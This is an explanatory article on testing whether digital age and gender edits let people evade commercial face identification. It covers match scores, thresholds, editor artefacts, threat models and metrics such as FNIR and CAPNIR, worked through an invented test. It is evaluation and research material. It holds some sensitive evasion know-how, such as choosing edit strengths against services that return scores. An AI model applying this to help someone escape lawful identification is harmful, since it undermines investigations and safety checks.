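# Age and gender edits as a way to evade commercial face identification

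## How face identification works and what a demographic edit is

Face identification software finds out who is in a photo by comparing the face with a database of named faces. Police forces use it to look for suspects, border agencies to check travellers, and photo apps to sort family pictures by person. The database is called the gallery, and the photo to be identified is called the probe. If the person in the probe is also in the gallery, their gallery entry is called the probe's mate, and the search succeeds if it returns the mate.

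On good photos these searches now rarely fail. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a set of slides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists the conditions under which a search always succeeds: a recent, leading algorithm, a mate in the gallery, a mate photo that is not too many years old, a probe of reasonable quality, and no manipulation of the image. A digital edit that makes someone look thirty years older violates the last condition and imitates a long gap between the two photos. If the edit lowers the mate's score far enough, the system misses a person it has on file. Researchers call this evasion, or sometimes dodging or concealment. To find out how easily it happens with a given commercial system, an evaluator first needs to know what the system does with a photo.

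### One search, from photo to score

Amazon Rekognition, the face service of Amazon's cloud company AWS, is a convenient example because AWS has published an outline of how it works. The outline, *Rekognition face matching*, describes four steps. First, the software finds the face in the image. It then crops out the head and turns it upright, so that every face reaches the next stage in roughly the same position. Next, it converts the crop into a "face vector", a list of numbers that most researchers call an embedding. Finally, it compares that embedding with another and scores how alike they are. Software that performs all four steps is called a matcher.

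Most of the difficulty is in the third step, which modern systems do with a neural network. *SoK* (Wenger, Shan and colleagues, 2021), a survey of tools that people use against face recognition, explains that developers train the network on millions of labelled photos, adjusting it until photos of one person give very similar embeddings and photos of different people give dissimilar ones. Since 2015, most developers have added a term to the training objective that directly pushes the embeddings of different people apart. Developers don't specify which features the network should use, and no single number in the embedding has to represent the nose or age. ArcFace, a widely used open-source matcher, produces 512 such numbers per face.

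The comparison itself is simple arithmetic. Many matchers use the cosine similarity of the two embeddings. For a probe embedding u and a gallery embedding v it is

s(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

where the top line multiplies the matching entries of the two lists and adds up the results, and the bottom line divides out the lengths of the vectors. The value is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Other matchers use the straight-line distance between the vectors, where a small number means a good match. A search in effect repeats the comparison for every entry in the gallery and sorts the results. The photos themselves play no part at this stage, since a Rekognition gallery holds only vectors.

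Vendors usually convert the raw value to their own scale. Rekognition's runs from 0 to 100. In Grother's slides, two portraits of John Lennon taken about five years apart score 6803.72 on a matcher from the French company Idemia and 0.4118 on one from Paravision, and both scores indicate strong matches. Readers therefore need to know which vendor's scale is being used to interpret a drop of ten points.

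### Identification, verification and the use of the score

Face verification uses the same technology to decide whether two photos show the same person, as when a phone unlocks or a passport gate checks a traveller against the photo stored in the passport's chip. Wenger and colleagues treat it as identification with a gallery of one person. Practitioners write 1:1 for verification and 1:N for identification, where N is the size of the gallery.

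Verification and identification differ in ways that matter for evasion. Someone at a passport gate normally wants to match, and a low score keeps the gate closed. Someone whose photo the police are searching may want not to match, and may not even know about the search. In identification, the mate has to score well, and to rank high in the list it also has to outscore almost everyone else in the gallery. AWS warns customers that larger collections carry more risk of containing two people who look alike. The same mate score could put someone first among a thousand people but far down the list among ten million.

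Grother distinguishes two uses of the sorted scores: "lights out" identification, in which the system identifies the person without human review, and investigation, in which it returns candidates for a human to review. Lights-out identification needs a threshold, a score below which the system reports no match. An investigation can work without a threshold, but the mate's rank matters because the reviewer checks only the top of the list.

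His worked example has eight candidates, with scores that start at 3.142 and 2.998 and go down to 0.016. A reviewer who accepts up to eight candidates sees them all. A system with a threshold of 3.0 returns only the first. Suppose now that the first candidate is the mate, and that an edit to the probe takes the mate's score down to 2.9 while the other scores stay where they are. The lights-out system reports nobody. The reviewer still has the right person in second place. To get the mate off the reviewer's list altogether, the edit would have to push its score down to about 0.016 or lower. (In practice the other scores move too, since the edit changes the probe's embedding, and people who happen to resemble the edited face move up.)

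So a modest fall in score can defeat an automatic system but make little difference to an investigator. Rank-1 accuracy, the usual headline figure, can hide very poor scores because it counts the share of probes whose mate comes first in the list, whatever its score. NIST (2019) reported that for at least 5% of images, the search often put the mate first but with a score too weak to distinguish true matches from false ones, so a person had to decide.

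The system's owner sets the threshold, which is a policy choice about which errors matter more. AWS's description of Rekognition gives 95 as an example for checking identity and 80 for sorting media, where photos of the same person vary more and a wrong match does little harm. For public safety and law enforcement, AWS recommends 99, with the matching used as a first step that narrows the field for human judgment. A strict threshold protects people from false matches, but it also means a smaller drop in the mate's score is enough for the system to miss the mate. A report that an edit "works" is therefore incomplete without the threshold.

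In *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), the UK's National Physical Laboratory examined the matcher that the Home Office has chosen for its national service. A police search there generally has two adjustable settings, the number of candidates to return and the threshold they must pass. For searches of images after an event, the laboratory assumed a list of up to 200 candidates, which more than one officer would typically judge. For a photo that an officer takes on the street with a phone, it assumed a list of six. An edit that moves the mate from first place to fortieth would completely defeat the phone search. In the search after an event, the mate would still be on the list, but the search could fail if the officers did not recognise a person whose apparent age or gender no longer fits the photo in front of them.

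### Commercial matchers and what an outsider can see

Commercial matchers are proprietary. Customers either license the software and run it themselves or send photos to the vendor's servers through a paid interface. The market exists largely because training a matcher is expensive, requiring a huge labelled collection of faces and a lot of computing. Wenger and colleagues note that many users, including large companies and government agencies, prefer to buy or license a trained network. They list criminal identification, border control and the security of shops and offices among the uses.

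Rekognition doesn't include a database of faces, so customers build their own galleries. AWS lists searches for missing children, entry to buildings, online identity checks and photo libraries as typical applications. The AWS service terms, last updated on 11 May 2026, prohibit police departments from using the face comparison feature in criminal investigations, except to help identify or locate missing persons. Results on Rekognition are therefore evidence about one capable commercial matcher, and only indirectly about the systems that police forces use.

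An outside tester builds a gallery, submits a probe image and reads the response. According to AWS's technical reference for this kind of search, *SearchFacesByImage*, the response lists matching faces in order of similarity, with a score for each, and includes the version number of the face model. The tester can request up to 4,096 faces. If the image contains several faces, the search uses the largest. If the software detects no face, it returns an error, and an optional quality filter can remove a poor-quality face before the search starts. A tester should log those cases separately, because a photo that never reached the comparison step provides no evidence about the match score.

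By default, Rekognition omits every match that scores below 80, in both searches and one-to-one comparisons. A tester therefore can't distinguish a mate that scores 79 after an edit from one that scores 5, because neither appears in the results. Measuring how far an edit lowers a score requires reducing this threshold before the first search.

The service does not release the embedding or the network's weights, so an outsider cannot directly measure how far an edit has moved a face in the vector space, or calculate which change to a photo would lower the score fastest. An outsider can get only scores and ranks, one query at a time. AWS also warns that a change to the service can alter its outputs, so the record of each test should include the version number and date.

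Rekognition was still open to this kind of testing in 2026. The AWS terms allow benchmarks if the tester discloses everything needed to repeat them, both to AWS and in any publication, and lets AWS benchmark the tester's own products in return. They forbid attempts to extract the model or its weights. They also let AWS keep submitted images to improve the service unless the customer opts out, and they make the customer responsible for getting consent from the people in the photos. Researchers who edit real people's faces need to settle image retention and consent before uploading anything.

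Face++, a Chinese service, also offers free initial access. The public demo of its *Face Search (1:N)* returns the five most similar faces from a collection, so a mate ranked sixth or lower does not appear. The search interface also provides confidence scores and thresholds for interpreting them. *Face Comparing (1:1)* gives a confidence score for any two photos, so a tester can still find out how the edited probe scores against its mate. Face++'s terms may or may not allow customers to publish such results, so they are worth checking beforehand.

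### What counts as a demographic edit

A demographic edit is a digital change to the apparent age or gender of one person's face, usually with adjustable strength. Apparent gender, which some papers call sex, means how masculine or feminine the face looks and implies nothing about the person's gender identity. Someone who uses the edit as an attack wants the photo to match its own mate less well. Grother similarly distinguishes two kinds of attacker in front of a camera: impersonators, who try to maximise their similarity score with somebody else, and evaders, who try to minimise the score with their own earlier enrolment.

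Some authors call these edits "demographic morphing", which is easily confused with the better-known morphing used in passport fraud, where two people's faces are blended into one image. *Face Morphing Attack Generation & Detection* (Venkatesh, Ramachandra and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual scenario. A person with a criminal record finds an accomplice who looks similar, and they combine their portraits. The accomplice applies for a passport with the blended photo, and the officer approves it because it resembles the applicant. Both people can then pass a border gate with the same genuine passport. The fraud is possible because many countries let applicants supply their own photo. Researchers have studied it since 2014, according to *Arc2Morph* (Di Domenico, Franco and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method that mixes the embeddings of the two faces, in equal parts by default.

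A two-person morph succeeds when match scores stay high. In *FATE MORPH*, its ongoing evaluation, NIST measures the fraction of morphs that match both contributors. A demographic edit has only one contributor and succeeds when the score drops. The remedies can also conflict, because a lower match threshold would catch more edited probes but also let more morphs through. A matcher's good result on morphs is therefore no evidence that it can handle age or gender edits.

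Attacks on age estimation also alter how old a face looks, but they target a different kind of system. An age estimator estimates a person's age from their face, and a website may then compare that estimate with a minimum age. It has no gallery and identifies nobody. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Face Age Verification Vulnerabilities Under Simple Appearance Manipulations*, drew stubble, moustaches, lipstick and eye makeup onto photos of children and counted how often the estimate crossed the 13-year threshold. Stubble changed the worst-affected model's result for about 61% of the children it had previously classified correctly. The experiment did not test whether a matcher would still have recognised those children. It could easily have done so, because a drawn beard may raise the estimated age and leave the embedding close to where it was.

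NIST tests these problems separately. Grother lists evaluations for one-to-one verification, one-to-many search, morph detection and age estimation, among others. None of the listed evaluations is for altered photos of a single person, so a buyer who wants to know about demographic edits has to consult academic experiments or run a test.

Those experiments grew out of work on more ordinary changes to photos. Researchers first studied retouched portraits, then the beautifying filters in phone apps, which smooth the skin or enlarge the eyes and alter apparent age only as a side effect. Generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces images and a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones, let researchers adjust age and gender by degrees. Di Domenico and colleagues recount that one of the earliest GAN methods for morphs produced images of 64 by 64 pixels, too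 small for a passport photo, and that later work with a GAN called StyleGAN reached 1024 by 1024. Diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in steps, came next. They brought editors that follow written instructions, such as a request to make the person in the photo look seventy, and require no image-editing skill.

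## Why changing apparent age or gender lowers a match score

Suppose a tester uses one of these editors to make a man's portrait look more feminine, and the match score against his enrolled photo falls from 0.64 to 0.44. There are three possible explanations. The embedding may encode cues to gender along with identity, so making the face more feminine changes its vector. The editor may have left artefacts in the picture or made changes that weren't requested, such as redrawing the nose. Or the edit may be so strong that the portrait now shows a different person.

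The cause of a lower score matters to an evaluator, though not to someone who only wants to evade identification. If changing gender cues alone can push the score for two images of the same person below the threshold, the matcher has a weakness that will probably appear with other editors and perhaps with real changes of appearance. If the editor damaged the picture, the result mostly reflects that editor, and its next version may behave differently. If the edited portrait shows somebody else, the matcher was right to reject it.

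### What an embedding holds besides identity

Although the training labels identify only the person, researchers can predict age and gender from the embeddings. *Beyond Identity* (2020) tested 113 attributes on two publicly available types of face embedding, and its classifier accurately predicted up to 74 of them. Age, hairstyle and beards were among the easiest to predict, although a matcher is supposed to ignore traits that can change. In *TEMPER*, Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on ArcFace embeddings. The classifiers distinguished men from women with 96% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, when tested on people who were not in their training data.

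A classifier may detect a cue that has little effect on match scores. Howard, Sirotin and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the Extent to Which Race and Gender Features Determine Identity*, measured how race and gender affected scores from five commercial algorithms. They had access only to the scores, as a customer would. They took 333 volunteers with self-reported race and gender, and compared photos from a 2018 trial of face cameras with earlier photos of the same people. They then averaged each algorithm's scores for each pair of people. All five algorithms tended to give two different people a higher score if they shared a gender and race.

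To measure how much of the variation in scores race and gender clustering accounts for, the researchers used principal component analysis, which breaks a table down into independent patterns and ranks them by how much of the variation each explains. They calculated a clustering index for each pattern, which is 0 if the people within each race and gender group are as spread out along the pattern as the whole sample, and 1 if everyone in a group sits at the same point. They then weighted each index by the variation its pattern explains and added the results. On average, race and gender clustering accounted for 10% of the variation in scores, ranging from 6% to 14% across the algorithms. For an iris recognition algorithm, used as a control, the figure was under 2%.

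Gender and race affect commercial scores, but most of the variation comes from something else. The 10% figure combines race with gender and leaves out age. It also describes differences among people, and nobody's apparent gender changed during the experiment, so a tester can't use it to calculate how many points an edit will take off a person's match score with another photo of themselves. The algorithms date from 2019, and current ones may differ.

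A developer could try to remove these cues, but the system would probably become less accurate. When Howard and colleagues rebuilt their tables without the patterns that clustered by race and gender, the scores for the same person and for different people moved closer together, which makes errors more likely. Öztürk and colleagues removed gender from ArcFace embeddings until their best classifier did little better than guessing. At a threshold that wrongly accepts one in a thousand pairs of different people, the share of same-person pairs that matched fell from 97.6% to 82.4%. Some of that loss may have little to do with gender, because compressing the embedding from 512 numbers to 22 without using gender labels lowered the match rate about as much. Öztürk and colleagues still give a general reason to expect some loss, which is that each person in their data has one gender label, so an embedding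 that identifies someone exactly also reveals the label.

### A toy example

Some invented numbers show how a small gender component could defeat one kind of search and barely affect another. Suppose every embedding has length 1, and a share a² of its squared length lies along a single "gender direction", positive for masculine faces and negative for feminine ones. Everything else about the face is in the remaining part, and s is the cosine similarity of the remaining parts of two photos. Two photos of the same man then score

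(1 − a²)s + a²

because their gender parts agree and contribute a². If an edit flips the gender part of the probe and leaves the rest alone, the score becomes

(1 − a²)s − a²

The drop is 2a², however good the original match was.

With a² = 0.1 and s = 0.6, the edit lowers the man's score against his mate from 0.64 to 0.44. For a woman in the gallery whose remaining part has a similarity of 0.15 with his, the edit raises the score from 0.035 to 0.235, because the two faces now share an apparent gender. The mate still ranks first by a wide margin, so an investigator with a list of candidates would see it, but a system with a threshold of 0.47 returns nobody.

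A woman would score higher than the mate if her remaining similarity were above about 0.38, which is more likely in a large gallery. With a weaker edit that only brought the gender part to zero, leaving an androgynous face, the mate would still score about 0.57 (after rescaling the vector to length 1), well above the threshold.

The same arithmetic shows why a tester can't infer the cause from the score. If the editor left the gender part alone but damaged the rest of the face, so that s fell from 0.6 to 0.38, the mate would again score 0.44.

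Gender in real embeddings does not lie along only one direction. If it did, erasing everything a linear classifier could use to detect gender would remove it. When Öztürk and colleagues tried this, the linear classifier's accuracy fell to 48%, no better than guessing, but a neural network still got gender right 96% of the time. The 10% that Howard and colleagues found happens to match a², but it is not an estimate of a².

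### Hair, beards and makeup

Much of what makes a face look masculine or feminine is on its surface, and people often change it. Several studies of unedited photos have measured how such changes affect match scores. They distinguish genuine scores, for two photos of the same person, from impostor scores, for photos of two different people, whether or not either is impersonating anyone.

*The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem* (Bhatta, Albiero and colleagues, 2022) compared pairs of photos from MORPH, a large collection of mugshot-style portraits. For white men, match scores were lower on average when one photo showed facial hair and the other a clean-shaven face than when the photos agreed, whether they showed the same man or different men. White women's photos showed a similar effect when hair filled more than half of one picture and less than a quarter of the other.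 Among African-American men, a bald man paired with a man with hair scored lower than two bald men did. In a check of 100 clean-shaven white men, the software that sorted the photos put 19 in the wrong group, which would tend to blur the measured effect of a beard.

Adding a beard to a clean-shaven probe photo will probably lower its match score with the mate, the same person's entry in the gallery, if the mate's photo is clean-shaven too. Other clean-shaven people in the gallery will also score lower, which helps the mate keep its rank. But bearded strangers will move up and may outrank the mate.

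Makeup works in a similar way. In *Analysis of Gender Inequality In Face Recognition Accuracy*, Albiero, Krishnapriya and colleagues (2020) ran ArcFace on photos of women, then on only those without makeup. Genuine scores rose, but so did impostor scores, which made different women harder to tell apart. The gap between the two kinds of score, measured relative to their spread, still grew by between 2% and 7% in the three collections they tested. The effect is modest, but it comes from the makeup people ordinarily wear in photos, and an editor can apply far more.

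Hair can also lower a match score by hiding part of the face. In *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy*, Albiero, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found that women's photos show less of the face on average, partly because women's hairstyles more often cover the ears and the sides of the face. In the MORPH portraits, matchers missed genuine matches more often for women than for men. When the researchers masked and paired the photos so that both groups showed about the same area of face, the matchers did as well on women as on men, or slightly better. In a web-scraped collection of Asian faces, the same step narrowed the difference but didn't remove it. An editor that gives a man long hair may therefore lower his score by covering his cheeks, regardless of how the hair affects his apparent gender.

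### Damage by the editor

*Can GAN-induced Attribute Manipulations Impact Face Recognition?* (Banerjee, Aggarwal and Ross, 2022) tested GANs that made women look masculine by adding facial hair and men look feminine by adding makeup. An added beard is part of the attack if a tester wants to know whether a popular app can defeat a search, but it is a confounder if the goal is to learn how the matcher responds to apparent gender. In that case, the test also needs an edit without the beard.

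Editing software makes these changes together partly because it learns from photos in which the features occur together. Few men in those photos wear lipstick and few women are bald, so the software can easily treat such features as part of gender. The editor in *Causal-Adapter* (2025) receives labels for gender, lipstick, baldness and hats during training so that it can learn to change one without changing the others.

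Editors also make changes that the requested edit does not require. *CounterFace* (Ramesh, Hooda and colleagues, 2024) lists four ways face editors go wrong: they may fail to make the requested change, make unrelated ones, alter the person's identity, or degrade the picture. Nair, Pandit and Kerner (2026), in *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing*, counted the unrelated changes. They gave six editors sequences of four written instructions about hair, accessories and pose, and used a multimodal language model to list the features of each picture before and after. On average, the editors made about 25 unrequested changes for every 100 instructions. When asked for a bob cut, for example, several also straightened the hair or turned it brown. Every editor made more of these changes to men's faces than to women's, and most made more to old faces than to young ones.

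None of the instructions concerned age or gender, yet for most of the editors, similarity to other photos of the same person fell by an average of 22% to 33% over the four steps. Some of that drop came from new hats and turned heads. But with Flux-Dev, similarity fell by more than 80%, and the editor scored only about 30 out of 100 for following instructions without unwanted changes. If a tester had used Flux-Dev for an age edit and looked only at match scores, the attack would have seemed very effective.

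An editor can also change apparent age when the instruction didn't request it. *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (2026), which covers 5,040 edits by three editors, treats any such change as identity drift. If a gender edit also adds ten years, a tester can't tell from the match score how much each change contributed.

A small drop in match score can mislead too. In a comparison of editors in *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* (2026), an older type of generative model often changed the contrast of the whole picture instead of the requested attribute. For gender edits, it caused the smallest drop in identity similarity of any editor. A tester who saw only that number might conclude that the matcher resists gender edits, when the editor had hardly made one. The usual check for damage, the reconstruction control, passes the photo through the editor with no change requested,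 so it can't reveal features that the editor redraws only when given an instruction.

### When the face no longer shows the same person

An image editor can follow its instruction and leave no visible flaw, but still produce a picture of someone else. If a portrait of a thirty-year-old man is edited to make him look eighty, the result might show how he could plausibly look at that age, or it might show an unrelated old man with the same pose and shirt.

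A matcher can't settle this. If it is sensitive to gender cues, it will register a change of identity whenever a gender edit succeeds as an attack, which is the effect under investigation. This problem is common in research on editors, where "identity preservation" often means a matcher's score. The similarity figures from Nair and colleagues also come from a matcher, so they mix all three causes.

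Researchers can instead ask people whether an edit preserves identity. Ramesh and colleagues surveyed 900 participants on 1,583 pairs of original and edited faces and found that 96.9% of the pairs kept the person's identity. This is encouraging, but software had already discarded the poor edits, and the dataset covers 20 attributes, including face masks and sunglasses. The result therefore doesn't show that changing someone's apparent age by forty years would preserve identity equally well.

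*When the Edit Changes the Patient* (2026) examines software that edits photographs of the retina. With all the text-guided methods it tested, stronger edits lost more of the features that identify an eye, and even minor edits could lose many of them. With one method, tuned only for realism and a successful edit, human readers judged the result to be a different eye more often than the same eye. For two of the three methods, a weaker setting preserved identity better with little loss of realism or edit success. Retinas differ from faces, and people have far more practice with faces, but a tester who picks whichever setting produces the most convincing old man could likewise end up with a face that looks like someone else's.

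The question judges are asked also matters. In *AlignFace* (2026), participants saw a reference face and two edited faces, and chose the edited face that looked more like the reference. These choices can rank edits by how much they change a face, but they don't show whether even the closer match still looks like the same person, so a tester has to ask that directly.

### Whether gender edits hurt more than age edits

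A gender edit may lower a match score more than an age edit because of how the network is trained. If the training photos of a celebrity span twenty years, the network has to learn to give them similar embeddings despite some signs of ageing. Very few people appear in the training data with two apparent genders, so the network isn't trained to produce similar embeddings across that change, and gender is useful for telling people apart.

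Leroy, Mastropietro and colleagues (2025) provide some support in *Attributes Shape the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models*. They tested five open-source matchers on photos of 1,965 celebrities with 40 yes-or-no labels, such as "male", "bald" and "smiling". For each label, they compared the distances between people who shared it with the distances between people who didn't. Labels that seldom vary across one person's photos, such as "male", tended to affect the distances most (variability and effect had a correlation of −0.57 to −0.66). They then trained two matchers, ArcFace and AdaFace, further on synthetic faces in which only one attribute varied for each person. Each matcher's measured invariance to an attribute was highest after training on that attribute, which is the mechanism the hypothesis needs.

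However, the attributes in the second experiment included age but not gender. Before the extra training, the matchers were most sensitive to age and head angle, so the original training photos, whatever range of ages they covered, had not made the networks insensitive to age.

In one study, the edit that caused more missed matches differed between two photo collections. Banerjee and colleagues used two GANs to edit 2,641 celebrity photos, one attribute at a time, and compared the results with the originals using ArcFace and another matcher, VGGFace. At a threshold that accepts 1% of pairs of different people, the gender edit caused more missed matches than the age edit in all four combinations of editor and matcher. With an editor called AttGAN, for example, ArcFace missed 47% of matches after the gender edit and 40% after the age edit. When they repeated the test with AttGAN on 495 photos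 from another collection, the age edit caused more missed matches. ArcFace missed 26% after the gender edit and 32% after the age edit, and VGGFace missed 47% and 55%.

Neither result isolates the effect of training. The gender edit also added beards and makeup, and AttGAN damages photos so much that those it had only reconstructed failed to match one another about as often as they failed to match the gender edits. Adding or removing eyeglasses hurt matching more than either demographic edit in most of the tests, even though people often appear both with and without glasses in ordinary photos. If variety in the training photos were all that mattered, the eyeglasses edit should have been among the least harmful. Banerjee and colleagues suspect that it disturbed the texture around the eyes and other landmarks.

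The two edits also have no common scale. Leroy and colleagues point out that, for continuous attributes in general, no change in one is naturally equivalent to a given change in another. Adding thirty years to a face might lower its match score more than slightly softening the jaw but less than completely changing the apparent gender, and neither comparison would explain why.

The training explanation is plausible but unproven. A fairer test would use age and gender edits that human judges rate as changing the face equally, then train a matcher further on images that show each face with two apparent genders. If scores recovered for gender edits but stayed the same for age edits, the explanation would have much stronger support.

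## Defining the attack and scoring it

To compare two edits or two matchers, researchers need to agree on what the attacker does and what counts as success, and they mostly haven't. In *Face De-Identification*, Wei, Yu and Zhao (2026) reviewed 112 methods of hiding who is in a photo and called for a standard benchmark. Some papers report recognition rates, while others report misclassification rates, success rates or ranks. Without a standard, the same set of searches can correctly be reported as a success rate of 0.5% or 40%.

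In a hypothetical test of a gender edit, the gallery holds one photo each of 1,000 people. The tester has 400 probes, each showing a different one of these people, and searches the gallery with each probe three times: unedited, after reconstruction only, and after the gender edit.

### Which photo the attacker alters

An attacker can alter the probe or the photo that goes into the gallery. For example, a person might post an artificially aged selfie, hoping that nobody can use it as a probe to find their name. If they instead send an edited portrait with a passport application, it may become a gallery entry that later searches with ordinary photos fail to match.

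With cosine similarity, the mate's score is the same whether the attacker edits the probe or the mate's gallery photo, because swapping the two vectors doesn't change the result. The rank can still differ, since editing the probe also changes the strangers' scores, while editing the gallery photo changes only the mate's score.

A photo can also serve as both probe and reference image. According to Wenger and colleagues, operators sometimes add the photos they search with to the gallery. US border authorities, for example, keep entry photos of foreign travellers as reference images. An edited probe that isn't matched to the person's existing photo could then be added to the gallery as a new person.

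An application photo may also serve first as a probe in a check for duplicates and then as a gallery entry. Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2022), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4A*, tested whether such a check could expose two-person morphs, using a gallery of 1.6 million people. With detectors set to wrongly flag one honest photo in 1,000, the best one caught 83% of morphs when the gallery held several earlier photos of the applicant, and 65% when it held just one and the accomplice was not enrolled. For new applicants with no earlier photo, it caught 0.2%. These figures don't carry over to demographic edits, but looking for a mismatch with an earlier photo also can't expose an edited application photo if the applicant has no earlier photo.

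The tester needs to state how many photos of each person the gallery holds and whether any of them are edited. If there are several photos of a person, the edit has to prevent a match with even the most similar one. In the invented test, only the probe is edited.

### Uploads and cameras

An attacker who uploads a file controls every pixel the service receives, although the service may then resize or compress the image. A change to the face itself, such as makeup, reaches the service only through a camera. Wei and colleagues note that lens distortion, sensor noise and compression can considerably weaken such physical attacks if the designer ignored these effects. Their examples are mostly finely tuned patterns. Broad changes such as grey hair and wrinkles should survive a camera better, but this needs testing.

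Some cases fall in between. In the passport procedure that Grother describes, the applicant prints the photo and mails it, and the passport office scans the print. Anyone testing that procedure should print and scan the edited photos.

The distinction also determines which standard applies. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 3* (2023), the international standard for testing defences against attacks on biometric systems, covers only attacks at the capture device, such as wearing a disguise or holding a printed face up to the camera. A separate proposed standard, ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection*, concerns attackers who feed false data into the system instead of presenting something to the sensor. If a police officer downloads an edited photo from social media and searches with it, nobody has attacked a camera or broken into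 a data stream. The 400 edited probes are such files, so the test falls outside the 2023 standard, though the standard's measures are still useful.

### What the attacker knows, and how many tries they get

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do. In *Generalized Attacks on Face Verification Systems*, Nazari, Branco and Jourdan (2023) assume a white-box attacker, meaning one with unrestricted access to the matcher. The attacker uses that access to alter a photo so that the matcher gets it wrong but people barely notice the changes.

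Someone using an ageing app knows little about the face identification system. Wenger and colleagues assume a person who has no special access to the system and controls only their own photos. They also assume that the operator isn't looking for that particular person. An operator looking for a specific person could use other methods, such as hiring a private investigator, so the match score would matter much less.

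A third attacker, between these two, can submit photos and see the scores. This person can try ten editing strengths and keep whichever scores lowest. If one try evaded the system 40% of the time and the tries were independent, at least one of three tries would succeed 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³). Tries with the same face are not independent, so the real gain would be smaller, but a test that allows three tries still measures a stronger attack than a test that allows one.

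Testers can fool themselves in a similar way. If they try twenty settings on the same 400 probes and report the most damaging one, part of its lead over the other settings is due to chance. They can avoid this by using probes from one group of people to choose the setting and probes from a different group to measure its effect.

The threat model should also state what the edit must preserve. Nazari and colleagues require that a person looking at the photo still recognise the original individual. Wei and colleagues want a face that neither software nor people can recognise, and that doesn't match anybody else. A demographic edit usually falls between these aims. A viewer may notice that the man in the photo looks seventy, but should find the photo believable and accept that it could show the same man.

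In the invented test, the attacker knows nothing about the matcher, uses one fixed setting for every photo and never sees a score.

### What counts as evasion

Grother enrolled a 2004 portrait of himself in a gallery with 12 million other people, then searched with other photos of himself, some in deep shadow or nearly in profile. Most searches returned the portrait first with a high score. Among the difficult ones, one returned it first but with a weak score, another returned it only with a single algorithm, in 15th place, and a third did not return it in the top 50. Whether each of those three searches counts as a miss depends on the threshold and the length of the candidate list.

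In the invented test, the system returns the top candidate if it scores at least 0.60. The six- and 200-candidate rows show what a reviewer would see without a threshold.

| Result for the mate | Unedited | Reconstruction only | Gender edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Ranks first | 396 (99%) | 390 (97.5%) | 340 (85%) |
| In the first six | 399 (99.75%) | 398 (99.5%) | 372 (93%) |
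| In the first 200 | 400 (100%) | 400 (100%) | 398 (99.5%) |
| Ranks first and passes the threshold | 392 (98%) | 380 (95%) | 240 (60%) |

After the gender edit, the automatic system misses 40% of the people, but only 15% of the mates lose first place. The edit keeps 7% of mates off a list of six candidates and 0.5% off a list of 200, the two list lengths that the National Physical Laboratory assumed for police searches. The 200-candidate result makes the search look more effective than it would be with a larger gallery, because the list contains a fifth of this one and even a mate placed at random would appear on it 20% of the time.

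### The measures and their formulas

For each of the n probes with a mate in the gallery, let s be the mate's score and r its rank before the edit, and let s′ be its score afterwards. The mean score drop is

mean drop = (1/n) × Σ (s − s′)

The gender edit lowers the average from 0.82 to 0.62, a drop of 0.20. Reconstruction alone accounts for 0.04 of that.

The cumulative match curve (CMC) gives the share of mates that appear within the first k places, for every k:

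CMC(k) = (number of probes with r ≤ k) / n

The first point on the CMC curve, CMC(1), is the rank-1 accuracy, which the edit lowers from 99% to 85%. The rest of the curve shows whether an edit moves mates to second place or much further down the ranking.

The false negative identification rate (FNIR) adds a threshold. In the notation of NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021), N is the number of people enrolled, R the number of candidates that somebody examines and T the threshold:

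FNIR(N, R, T) = (number of probes with r > R or s < T) / n

With R = 1 and T = 0.60, the FNIR in the example is 2% before editing, 5% after reconstruction and 40% after the gender edit. If T is low enough to let every candidate through, as in an investigation, FNIR equals 1 − CMC(R).

FNIR means little without its counterpart, the false positive identification rate (FPIR). Measuring FPIR takes another set of photos, of people who are not in the gallery:

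FPIR(N, T) = (searches for people not enrolled that return anyone at T or above) / (all searches for people not enrolled)

Suppose the tester ran 1,000 such searches with unedited photos and chose a threshold of 0.60 because ten of them returned somebody at that setting. The full result is then an FNIR of 40% at an FPIR of 1%. The tester should set the threshold before looking at the edited probes and use it for all three versions, as a real operator would.

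The equivalent errors for one-to-one comparisons are the false non-match rate (FNMR) and the false match rate (FMR):

FNMR(T) = (same-person pairs that score below T) / (all same-person pairs)

FMR(T) = (different-person pairs that score T or above) / (all different-person pairs)

FNMR doesn't depend on the other people in the gallery. Suppose that in five of the 160 missed searches the mate scored above 0.60, but a stranger ranked first. Those five count towards FNIR but not FNMR, so FNMR is 155 out of 400, or about 39%.

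Finally, a tester can ask how often the edit succeeds against people whom the system could find in the first place:

attack success = (probes identified before the edit and missed after it) / (probes identified before the edit)

If all 240 people identified after the edit were among the 392 identified before it, attack success is 152 out of 392, or 39%. This differs from the FNIR of 40% because it excludes the eight people the system missed before the edit. Nazari and colleagues define one photo as dodging another whenever the distance between them is above the threshold. That is a sensible condition for a single comparison, but counting every case that meets it as a successful attack would include photos that didn't match even before the edit. The difference is small here but could be large with blurry photos.

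If the software finds no face in some of the edited photos, the simplest solution is to report FNIR twice, once counting these photos as misses and once leaving them out.

### The standard measures for concealment

The ISO/IEC standard calls a person who tries to avoid recognition a biometric concealer. Its measure for verification systems is the concealer attack presentation reject rate (CAPRR), the proportion of concealment attempts that end in a rejection. For identification systems, it uses the concealer attack presentation non-identification rate (CAPNIR), the proportion of attempts in which the concealer's own record is not among those returned. Both rates are calculated separately for each "species" of attack, meaning a class of attacks produced by the same method. For edited photos, the closest equivalent would be all edits made by one editor with one instruction at one strength.

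For some uses, CAPNIR instead counts only the attempts in which the system returns nobody. ISO/IEC gives the example of a block-list, where a concealer may want an empty result because any returned name could prompt a human operator to check. In the invented test, the five searches that returned a stranger would count under the first definition but not the second, so the rate would be 40% under the first and 39% under the second. The gap could be much wider with a larger gallery or a looser threshold.

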